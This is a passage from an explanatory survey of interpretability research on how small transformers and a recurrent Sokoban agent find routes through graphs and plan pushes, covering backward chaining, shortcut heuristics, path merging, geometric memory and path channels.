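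### Joining partial paths

Another of the paper's example trees has root 9 and goal 11, which are nine edges apart:

9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11

The root's other child is 7, which starts a dead-end chain of six nodes. Five fetches from the goal give nodes 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15. Node 15 is still four edges below the root, so these fetches don't determine whether to step from the root to 1 or to 7.

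The network gets further up the tree by climbing from several nodes at once. To do this, it uses positions in the prompt whose content it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges or parent tokens that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In layer 1, a register token receives a node from the tree as a starting point, or subgoal. The deduction heads then climb from that node and from the goal at the same time.

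Suppose, for illustration, that one register token starts at 6 and another at 13. After layer 4, three fetches have taken place at each position:

| Position | Starting node | Nodes fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 11 (the goal) | 10, 12, 6 |
| First register token | 6 | 0, 15, 13 |
| Second register token | 13 | 5, 1, 9 |

The chain from the goal ends at 6, where the first register's chain begins, and that chain ends where the second register's begins. In the last two layers, the final position can copy in both registers' chains. The merged chain runs from 11 to 9 and passes through 1, so the network should step to 1. The network has traced nine edges with six layers because different positions can fetch in parallel.

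The register tokens start climbing without any information about the goal, which comes after the edge list. Where each token starts depends mostly on its position. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Whether the partial paths fit together is therefore partly luck, because the starting nodes don't depend on the goal or the tree's overall shape.

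To test whether the register tokens hold paths, the researchers inferred a path from the tokens the heads attended to at each register, then trained a probe to read that path from the activations after layer 4. The probe's F1 score was 92.8%. Because its labels come from the attention patterns, the probe confirms that the registers store what the heads appeared to copy, but it doesn't by itself show that the network uses this information.

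Patching shows that the contents of the register tokens matter on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these tokens after layer 4 with activations from another tree, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths, which is where the climb from the goal should run out. Because the replacements came from a different tree, they changed everything the registers held, so patching alone doesn't show which contents matter. The probe suggests that the relevant contents are paths. Even on long paths, the network's answer didn't depend entirely on the registers.

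These registers complicate one test for telling backward chaining from forward search, which checks whether nodes near the goal or nodes near the root appear first. In the illustration, the second register fetches node 1, the correct next move, in layer 3, when the climb from the goal has only reached node 12. Someone who looked for the next move at every position could find it early and conclude that the network was searching forward from the root. The order distinguishes the two methods only at the final position, or on paths short enough that the registers don't matter.

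### A fallback that ignores the goal

On long paths the network also relies on a rule of thumb that favors children of the current node that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a one-step lookahead. Probes at the final position found no information about the current node's children after layer 4 (an F1 score of 0%), but the score rose to 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6. Probes for whether those children were leaves scored 0%, 50% and 96% after the same layers.

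The heads in the last two layers produce this preference indirectly. They attend to the child token of every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. Nodes already on the path also lower their own logits, which makes the network less likely to go back.

Suppose the network is at node 7 in the first example tree and must choose between 6, which leads to 13, and 5, which is a leaf. The heads skip the edges from 7 to its two children, so neither child's score is lowered. The edge 6 → 13 raises the score of 6, but no edge starts at 5 to raise its score, so 6 ends up with the higher score. Elsewhere in the tree, the edge above a node such as 15 lowers its score and the edge below raises it by roughly the same amount. A leaf such as 12 has only the edge above it, which lowers its score.

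The rule doesn't depend on the goal, and would favour 6 over 5 even if the goal were 5. The network would still get that puzzle right, because a single fetch from 5 leads back to 7. The rule looks one step ahead, but it computes nothing that connects that step to the goal, so it is a shortcut in the same sense as the colour rule.

The rule works well on long paths because, in a tree of 16 nodes, a long path leaves little room for side branches. A path of 13 edges uses 14 nodes, so only two remain. They can hang from two different nodes on the path, which can happen in 78 ways, or one can hang from the other, which can happen in 13 ways. In the first arrangement, every wrong turn is a leaf, and the rule avoids it unless it is next to the goal. There the goal is a leaf too, but one backward fetch is enough to choose correctly. In the second arrangement, the wrong turn has a child, so the rule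 doesn't help. A path of four edges leaves 11 nodes for side branches, so wrong turns often look as promising as right ones, but climbing from the goal is enough on paths this short.

The rule is therefore most useful where the climb fails, and training a network to minimise its errors should favour learning both. This also means the 99.7% accuracy can't be credited to backward chaining alone. The rule would probably fail more often on trees with different shapes, such as larger ones with long paths and deep side branches.

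As a final test of the whole account, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left intact whatever the last two heads read from register tokens and child tokens. This recovered most of the network's performance at all path lengths, which shows that what the simple account missed on long paths lies in those contributions. It is weaker evidence that they have described the contributions correctly, because the test did not scrub them.

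### Planning or following pointers?

For paths of up to five edges, the network does well on the four questions about goal representation, its effect on action, the intermediate steps, and recomputation. The probes can read the goal from the positions where the network chooses its moves, and the goal is a random leaf, so no other cue reveals it. To test the goal's causal role, Sheshadri and colleagues used their earlier version of the network and patched activations between two prompts with the same tree but different goals. Replacing the goal's activations before layer 1 strongly affected which branch the network chose, but replacing them after layer 1 had little effect because the network had already copied the goal elsewhere.

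However, the prompt names the goal leaf, and the network computes a route to it. Editing the representation does nothing that naming a different leaf in the prompt wouldn't do. The result therefore can't show what a goal would look like if training had instilled it in the network without anyone stating it.

The scrubbing results support the claim that the network represents and uses the intermediate steps by showing that certain swaps are harmless. A more direct test would change an intermediate step and check for a specific error. In the first example tree, layer 3 writes node 1. Replacing it with node 4, which is on the other side of the tree, should make the next two fetches 14 and 10, and the network should step to 14 instead of 3. The paper reports no edit of this kind.

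The network appears to recompute paths, because it handles new combinations of goals and edges that it could not have stored. Sheshadri and colleagues also compared two graphs that differed in one edge. Inserting the activations at that edge's position from one graph's run into the other's had a large effect on the output. A policy compiled for a fixed tree would not respond to the edge list this way.

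Although the training lists were shuffled, Brinkmann and colleagues say that their analysis covers only lists in backward order, which start with the leaves and end at the root. On other lists, Sheshadri and colleagues saw tokens inside the edge list also attend to edges higher in the tree. The child token in 14 → 10, for example, attended to the earlier edge 7 → 14 and then to 8 → 7. This is possible only when the parent's edge comes first, and in backward order it always comes later. The detailed account thus describes the network on inputs that rule out one of its possible methods. Brinkmann and colleagues' preliminary observations suggest that the mechanism is similar for other orders, with different register tokens. They also studied a single trained network, and they cite earlier work in which small changes to the training set-up led networks to learn quite different algorithms for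 the same task.

The larger doubt is whether the network is planning or only following pointers, since every node has one parent. The network comes closest to choosing between routes when it merges partial paths and uses only those that connect to its own path, but here it again matches nodes without judging which path is better.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, show how little machinery the climb requires. They study a transformer with a single layer that writes each step down and reads it back before taking the next. Its input already pairs each child with its parent. To write the path from the goal up to the root, one attention head is enough. Let the columns of *A* be the vectors that stand for the nodes, and *B* the head's trainable weights. The head works if

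$$A^{\top} B A = \alpha I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. This means that a node's match with itself scores *α* and its match with any other node scores 0. As *α* grows, the head attends only to the edge whose child is the current node, and copies out the parent. Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary training finds weights like these, and that they work on trees the network has not seen.

Writing the path from the root down is harder, because a node may have two children and only one leads to the goal. The one-layer network first writes the path upwards and then reverses it. It needs a second head to track which stage it is in and to switch at the root. The six-layer network has to give the same answer without writing out the upward path, so it holds that path in its layers instead.

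The basic operation is an exact match followed by a copy, as one would expect of a network that follows pointers. But Yang and colleagues trained their network to write out the upward path, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs only on paths from the root down. Each of those paths is the only one possible, so the examples didn't reveal how it was found, and the network learned to start from the goal without being shown how.

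If computing a route while acting is enough for planning, this network plans on short paths. On long paths, it combines the same process with partial paths it prepared before reading the goal and with a rule that doesn't depend on the goal. If planning also requires weighing alternatives, tests on trees can't show whether the network can plan. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second network on graphs with several routes between nodes and found heads in it that step back from the goal, but they examined this network only briefly.

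Sheshadri and colleagues count any iterative procedure for choosing actions to achieve a goal as planning or search, so they describe their circuit as a step towards explaining both. They also warn of "big disanalogies" between the algorithms that solve such small problems and the realistic planning that concerns safety researchers. Brinkmann and colleagues mostly speak of reasoning. They conclude that the network performs deductive reasoning up to a certain depth and then relies on simple heuristics, and they take this as support for the view that transformers can do more than memorise patterns. They also suggest that transformers may tend to learn highly parallel methods for search and planning, because a network that must produce its answer in one pass has few layers but many positions at which to compute. They don't claim that transformers can reason in general, or that large language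 models would solve the same puzzle in the same way.

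## When training on graphs produces search and when it produces shortcuts

Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to climb from the goal although its training examples showed only paths from the root down. On a puzzle that looks even easier, the same kind of training can leave a model guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed this puzzle, the path-star task. Several arms of equal length leave one start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at the goal. Here is an example with five arms:

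```
40 → 7  → 61 → 18 → 93
40 → 22 → 5  → 77 → 34
40 → 58 → 13 → 86 → 2   (goal)
40 → 71 → 49 → 30 → 66
40 → 95 → 27 → 11 → 54
```

The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, followed by the start, 40, and the goal, 2. The model should continue from 40 with 58, 13, 86, 2. Each puzzle has new node names, so memorizing answers doesn't help. The route back from the goal never branches, so three look-ups are enough to find 86, 13 and 58.

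### A shortcut created by the training method

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing. When a model learns to predict a node, its input contains the correct earlier nodes, even if the model would have predicted different ones. To predict 13 after 58, it only has to find the edge 58 → 13 and copy the second node. It can predict 86 and 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its coach's involuntary cues. The rule doesn't use the goal, and it fails only at the first step, because five edges leave 40.

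Once a model has learned to copy the next edge, only the first node is left to learn from. Predicting that node takes three correct look-ups in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward getting only two right. With ten candidate operations for each look-up, training would have to find one sequence among 1,000, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the arm. This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much shorter for a model biased toward repeating the same operation at every step, which is all this puzzle needs.

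They trained three models on 200,000 puzzles: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large (which had already learned from ordinary text), and Mamba, which has a different architecture. For puzzles the size of the example, the percentages of correct paths were:

| | Standard training | Path written in reverse | Earlier nodes hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1 | 100 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
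| Mamba | 20.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

After standard training, all three models did about as well as picking one of the five arms at random and following it to the end. To check that the models had learned the copying rule, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. The models then followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

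In the reversed version, the model writes 2, 86, 13, 58, 40. Each node has only one possible successor, so copying from the edge list is the correct method. The near-perfect scores show that these models can learn every look-up the task requires. GPT-2 Large, trained to produce only the first node of the forward path, was right 18.9% of the time. The first node is therefore too hard to learn alone, and the copying rule hinders learning it by using up the training signal from the later nodes, not by interfering directly.

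This suggests why Brinkmann and colleagues' network avoided this problem. In their first example tree, a network that has moved from 10 to 3 still has to choose between 1 and 7, so copying an edge isn't enough. Their goals were also at many different distances from the root. The training data therefore included some choices that needed one look-up, some that needed two, and so on, whereas every path-star puzzle with arms of this length requires all three look-ups for its only real choice.

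### Supplying the missing steps

Yang and colleagues' one-layer transformer writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it. Writing out these steps makes this kind of problem learnable. In the tree with root 10 and goal 9, the model would write 15, 1, 3, 10 and then 3, 1, 15, 9. At node 10, it doesn't have to search for the right child because 3 is already next to 10 in the upward path.

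Every written node provides its own training signal, so the model never has to learn a sequence of hidden look-ups all at once. In the upward half, the attention head scores the matching edge α and everything else 0. With 15 edges and separate entries for the root and the goal, the share of attention on the correct edge at the first step is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+16}$$

This is 6% when α = 0, about 90% when α = 5 and more than 99.9% when α = 10. Even a small increase in α improves the answer, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, can raise α gradually. Yang and colleagues also prove that the second head learns through gradient descent to switch direction at the root, without being assigned that role. The proof assumes training examples that spell out the upward path.

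Some changes to training let models solve the path-star task without writing the path in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with a dummy token (last column of the table), which left nothing to copy. The two models trained from scratch could not learn the task this way, but GPT-2 Large did. Its accuracy rose first for the nodes closest to the goal. In the example, it would have learned to find 86 first, then 13, then 58. This fits a solution that works backward, but the trained model doesn't necessarily compute the nodes in the order it learned them.

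In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) hid or replaced only some of the earlier nodes. If 58 and 13 are hidden, the model can find 86 with one look-up from the goal. Finding 13 with 58 hidden takes two look-ups, and finding 58 takes three, so the same arm now provides an easy, a medium and a hard problem. Small standard transformers could then learn the task, although they struggled as the arms became longer or more numerous. Hiding nodes doesn't always encourage backward reasoning, because if only 13 is hidden, the model can also reach 86 by following two edges forward from 58.

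Frydenlund argues that the copying rule isn't the only cause of the failure, and that a model can learn the task even when training doesn't prevent the rule. On this account, the model succeeds when training breaks the problem into easier parts.

An earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), replicated the original failure and proved that transformers can solve the task. One of its constructions passes the name of each arm's last node back along the arm, one edge at a time, until it reaches the node next to the start. The paper also describes a case in which success isn't evidence of search. When the edges of each arm stayed together in the prompt and the question came first, small transformers learned the task in all 11 trials for each number of arms from two to five. But with the edges in that order, the correct first node is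 always a fixed number of positions before the goal, so a model can find it without following any edges.

Another approach is to train a model to predict several upcoming nodes at once. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses mathematically how such training shapes what a simplified transformer learns about which nodes share an edge and which can reach each other. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a backward pattern in a small model. In one puzzle, the edges are 3 → 7, 7 → 2, 3 → 6 and 6 → 0, the start is 3 and the goal is 0. When the model has to produce 6, its first layer attends sharply to the goal. The same model does not show this pattern when it is trained to predict only the next node.

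A path this short needs only one backward look-up, so it can't show whether the model repeats the operation. The paper reports similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes, where one look-up isn't enough. Attention patterns show where a model reads from, but establishing that each look-up provides the input for the next would require interventions.

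### Training data that defeats heuristics

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, changed the graphs instead of the training method. Each input contains a directed acyclic graph, which has one-way edges and no loops. Unlike in a tree, a vertex can have several parents. Given a start and a goal, the model outputs only the next vertex on a route between them, so it has no earlier answers to copy from.

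In one example from Saparov and colleagues, the edges are 8 → 3, 3 → 6, 8 → 4, 4 → 1 and 2 → 3, the start is 8, and the goal is 6. The correct next step is 3. Both branches from 8 continue for two steps, so the model has to look two steps ahead to tell them apart. They measure difficulty by this number, which we can call the search depth. It is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest other branch from the start, whichever is smaller.

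They first generated simple random graphs. Most had a depth of only 1 or 2, and depths above 6 almost never occurred. To get harder puzzles, they built a second set, the balanced graphs, around a chosen depth *L*:

1. They draw a chain of *L* edges from the start to the goal.
2. They add wrong branches from the start, each with *L* or *L* + 1 edges.
3. They add a chain that leads into the start. Without it, a model could recognise the start as the only vertex with no parent.
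4. They attach further vertices, with up to three parents and three children each, so that the number of edges at a vertex doesn't give the answer away.

Brinkmann and colleagues' network has a fallback rule that favors children with children of their own. The second step would make this rule ineffective because, for any depth above 1, the first vertex on every wrong branch also has a child.

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples of each kind, including star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms. The models' accuracy on new graphs, in percent, was:

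| Training graphs | Simple random graphs | Balanced, depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 12 | Depth 16 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, all depths | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, depth 12 or less | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

(At depth 20 a graph of 41 vertices, the largest these models could take, has room for only two branches, so guessing would score about 50%.)

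The first row shows that a high test score may mean little. The model was right on 99% of new graphs of the kind it had trained on, but failed at depth 5 because its training included so few graphs that deep. The last model handled depths 13 and 14, just beyond its training range, but performed at chance by about depth 17.

The model trained on star graphs also solved new star graphs perfectly, although it learned only from the first step. GPT-2 Large could not do this. Its experiment differed from that of Saparov and colleagues, who varied the lengths of the arms, used over 4,000 times as many examples, and let every position attend to every other. Frydenlund attributes the difference in results to subtle changes in the task that let a model learn the problem in parts.

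### Merging sets of reachable vertices

To find out how these networks solve the task, Saparov and colleagues traced their computations on individual graphs. They changed each attention weight and kept those that affected the answer, either directly or through later layers. They then replaced vertex names in the input to see which names each remaining attention operation depended on. Finally, they discarded every operation they could not connect to the answer through a sequence of explained steps.

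The result was an algorithm they call path merging. Each vertex keeps a set of the vertices it can reach. At each layer, a vertex picks another vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. On a chain that runs from vertex 1 to vertex 9, the sets can grow as follows:

| | Vertex 1 can reach | Vertex 3 can reach | Vertex 5 can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
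| After layer 2 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 |
| After layer 3 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 6–9 |
| After layer 4 | 2–9 | 4–9 | 6–9 |

In layer 4, vertex 1's set already contains 5, so everything that 5 can reach is added to it. The distance covered can double with each layer after the first, so six layers could cover 32 steps, compared with five for a circuit that fetches one parent per layer. The trained networks didn't always make the largest merge available, because they had more layers than they needed and training didn't require it. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the model trained on depths up to 12 failed on much deeper graphs.

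In the network trained on balanced graphs of all depths, the method detected path merging in 92% to 99% of the examples at each depth, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. An example counted as path merging if information about every vertex on the route reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges.

The network can meet this criterion and still answer incorrectly. In the network trained on simple random graphs, the method found path merging in 88% of examples at depth 5, where the network answered correctly only 26% of the time. In many cases, information about the route evidently reached the final position, but the network still chose the wrong vertex. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

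### Backward, forward or neither

Path merging, as Saparov and colleagues describe it, can run in either direction. If each vertex stores the set of vertices it can reach, the network should step to a child of the start whose set contains the goal. If each vertex instead stores the set of vertices that can reach it, the network should step to a child of the start that appears in the goal's set.

Path merging builds sets for all the vertices at once, so it is neither a forward search, which spreads out from the start, nor a backward search, which spreads out from the goal. It can do most of this work without using the goal, much as the register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' network climb the tree before the goal appears in the prompt. Short connections form first all over the graph and longer ones form later, so the order in which intermediate steps appear wouldn't identify a direction.

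The network still plans in the sense that, when it acts, it computes a series of links between its move and the goal. It does this for graphs it has never seen, without chaining back from the goal. A patching experiment could distinguish merging from backward chaining. If someone swapped in a different goal after most of the merging had finished, a network that merges all the sets could still use them to find the right move, while a network that had used those layers to chain back from the old goal would have to start again.

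### Larger graphs and larger models

The networks became much harder to train as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs whose maximum size ranged from 8 to 50 vertices, repeating each run from 14 random starting points. After 236 million examples, most runs on the smallest graphs had learned the task, but almost none on the largest had.

Making the model larger didn't solve this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, model size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to learn the task, across models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The result was similar for transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones, a design closer to that of current language models.

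Writing out intermediate steps helped less than one might expect from Yang and colleagues' proof. In one version of the task, the model had to continue a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end before backing up to try another. In the other, it repeatedly picked a visited vertex and then one of its unvisited children. Models with three or four layers could learn both versions, but larger graphs still made learning harder, and extra parameters didn't help. The two results don't conflict, because Yang and colleagues' model only had to follow a single parent upwards, while the models in these tasks had to keep track of several open branches.

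Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training is unlikely to give future transformers a robust ability to search, though they say much larger models might acquire it. Their experiments are better evidence about small networks trained only on graph puzzles.

### When the graph is stored in the weights

In all these experiments, the edges appear in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained models on a single fixed path-star graph in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). The models were trained on each edge as a separate fact, in both directions. For 75% of the arms, they were also trained to name the first node from the last. For the remaining arms, they had seen every edge but never the first and last nodes paired.

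Models could not learn to predict the first node when the graph was in the prompt. In this setup, both a transformer and Mamba learned to predict it on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100% on the held-out arms. The arms were up to ten steps long, and the models received no training signal for the intermediate steps.

One would expect this to be very hard if a model stored its edges as a look-up table, since it would have to chain as many as ten look-ups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast such a table with what they call geometric memory. If Φ(*u*) is the vector that represents node *u*, the two kinds of memory score the connection between *u* and *v* as

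$$\text{table: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometry: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

In the table, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix *W* records which nodes share an edge. In the geometric version, the vectors themselves carry that information, because nodes close together in the graph have similar vectors.

Suppose the last node of an arm has the vector (0.9, 0.2), and the first nodes of three arms have the vectors (0.8, 0.3), (−0.7, 0.6) and (0.1, −0.9). Their dot products with the last node's vector are 0.78, −0.51 and −0.09, so the model picks the first arm. It does this in one comparison of learned vectors, without working through the ten steps of the route.

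The vectors in the trained models had this structure, with the last node of each arm closer to the first node of its own arm than to those of other arms. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, the models failed to learn the task. The structure also appeared in models that had learned only the edges, and these models became highly accurate on unseen arms after a little further training on first nodes. A plausible intuition is that if 7 has to resemble 61, and 61 has to resemble 18, then 7 and 18 will end up similar too. But this doesn't explain why a model would learn the geometry rather than a table. On tiny graphs, a table can form within two training steps, while the geometry takes about 100.

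A model with geometric memory makes choices that depend on the goal, and it succeeds with goals it never saw in path-finding examples, but it doesn't compute the intermediate steps when it acts. It has a kind of compiled policy, in which training has turned the graph's connections into positions. Tests that change only the goal can't distinguish it from an agent that works back from the goal through parents stored in its weights. Because the prompt doesn't list the graph's edges, a tester also can't rearrange them to see whether the model adapts.

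Probes could also mislead here. All the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, so a probe might decode the intermediate nodes from the goal's vector before the model has computed anything.

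## Networks that play Sokoban and chess

Researchers have found representations of later moves inside networks that play Sokoban and chess. For Sokoban, they have also worked out much of how the network arrives at those moves. These networks could have relied more on rules of thumb than networks that only find routes through graphs, since a good player can recognise many strong moves without working out what follows from them.

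Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of walls and floor squares, some of which are targets. The player steps up, down, left or right and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target sometimes does this, because the box may then block the others.

### An agent trained without a planner

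In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a family of networks called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) and trained them on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure. The best version, DRC(3,3), has three layers that run three times for every step the agent takes, or nine sequential rounds of computation.

Each layer keeps 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. To update a square, a layer applies a grid of weights, called a kernel, to that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The maps persist from one step to the next, so the network can continue computing a plan while the agent moves.

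In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels. Each level is a 10 × 10 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

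Guez and colleagues had argued from behaviour that the agent plans. Part of their evidence was that it solves more levels if it sees the opening board several times before it is allowed to move. In the 2024 copy of the agent, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. One wouldn't expect a compiled policy to gain from seeing the same board again. The extra time helped more on levels with long solutions, and it also helped on levels where the first box can block the others. Without it, the agent pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early.

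The agent also gives itself more time to plan by often walking in a circle near the start of a level. The plan that probes read from its activations changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained an agent that could also stand still, with a slightly smaller penalty than for walking. This agent replaced some of the circling with standing still, but the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed the same. This suggests that the agent circles to delay its first push rather than to change its position.

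### Reading the plan with probes

The 2024 study's best probe worked on one square at a time and predicted which way a box would next leave it, if any would. On hard levels it reached an F1 score of 86.4%, and it could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe would read a different direction, then checked whether the agent pushed the box that way. It did in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, that push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

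A probe for the next target did much worse, with an F1 score of 54.3%. Editing the representation it read changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 4.6% of cases. The boxes' routes were therefore much easier to find and edit than anything resembling a decision to fill a particular target.

At about the same time, Bush and colleagues (2025) found a similar plan representation and showed on hand-made levels that editing it changes what the agent does. From the way the decoded plans grew, they also suggested that the network searches from both ends at once. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI research agents the same question and a trained network, but withheld Bush and colleagues' results. The agents recovered 75.8% of those findings on average, and did best on what probes can decode. They didn't discover that the network plans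 in both directions, which seems to be the hardest finding to recover.

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network made it. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that DRC(3,3) doesn't do this. The researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't correspond to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine on the same level.

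### Maps of future pushes

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the plan can be read directly from individual channels, which they call path channels, without a probe. A high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, two squares have high values in a box-down channel and the next two have high values in a box-right channel.

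By inspecting all 96 channels, they sorted them into these groups:

| Group | Channels | What a high value on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box here will get pushed in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next step |
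| Entities | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the steps from about 10 to 50. The network needs both kinds when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

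The researchers tested whether these channels hold the plan by erasing what each channel had carried over from earlier steps and letting the network recompute it from the latest board alone. This removes long-term memory but leaves short-term computation mostly intact. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

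Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe, and the margins of error overlap. Edits to the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the corresponding probe. The researchers attribute the lower success rate for the agent-movement channels to steps on which the agent is pushing a box, when the box-movement channels determine its action.

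The labels are approximate. A linear model that predicts each channel from the board and the future moves reached a correlation of 66.4% for box-movement channels and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. Without the future moves, the correlation was below 20% for every channel, so the channels represent much more than the current board.

### Extending paths from both ends

The network builds its plan in these maps. First, kernels that take the image as input activate a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen each path one square at a time.

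Suppose a corridor has seven squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The box needs a push to the right from each of the squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the process, the box-right map fills in like this:

| | From the box | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 6 |
| After one extension | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| After two extensions | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

The forward kernel uses the fact that a push to the right from square 1 would move the box to square 2. The backward kernel uses the same fact in reverse. A push from square 5 could have brought a box to square 6, so the kernel activates square 5, and then square 4 in the same way. This is backward chaining, and the links between squares come from the kernels, as part of what the network has learned about how boxes move, rather than from a list of edges.

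Separate kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's map to another's. They have smaller weights than the kernels for straight lines, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a path from running through them.

The maps for the boxes then feed the maps for the agent. For example, one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel but shifts it up by one square, to where the agent must stand to push the box down. The last channels in the sequence pick out the agent's next step.

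This evidence differs in kind from the ablations because it comes from the weights, which are the same for every level. It is still an idealisation, because the clearest pictures of the kernels are averages over many of them, and most individual kernels differ from the average pattern by a shift or an extra square or two.

### A dead end, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a 20 × 20 Sokoban level in which working backward leads to a dead end. Unlike the tree puzzles, this level tests whether a network can abandon a bad route.

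1. Soon after the level starts, one path grows forward from the box and another backward from the target.
2. The path from the target reaches a junction, D1. It can go on upwards, which means that the box would arrive from above through a series of downward pushes. It can also turn left, which means that the box would arrive through pushes to the right.
3. Both continuations become active, one in the box-down map and one in the box-right map. The first is much stronger because the kernels for straight lines have larger weights, so the path goes on upwards.
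4. At D2 the path meets a wall and turns, continuing in the box-right map until it meets another wall at D3. By then the agent is at step 5.
5. The wall at D3 produces a strong negative value. The kernels that extend paths also spread negative values, so this one travels back along the path from D3 towards D2 and weakens it.
6. The box-down activation at D1 weakens as well, and the alternative in the box-right map can now grow.
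7. By step 9, the new path from the target has met the path from the box, and the plan is correct.

To check this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values on the wall squares near D3 to positive ones. The network then did not abandon the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned push had faded sharply after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

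The choice between routes depends on what the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. On each square, the short-term maps for different directions inhibit each other, and the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes (down then right, or right then down), both appear at first, but within two steps only one remains. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right maps, both routes stayed active.

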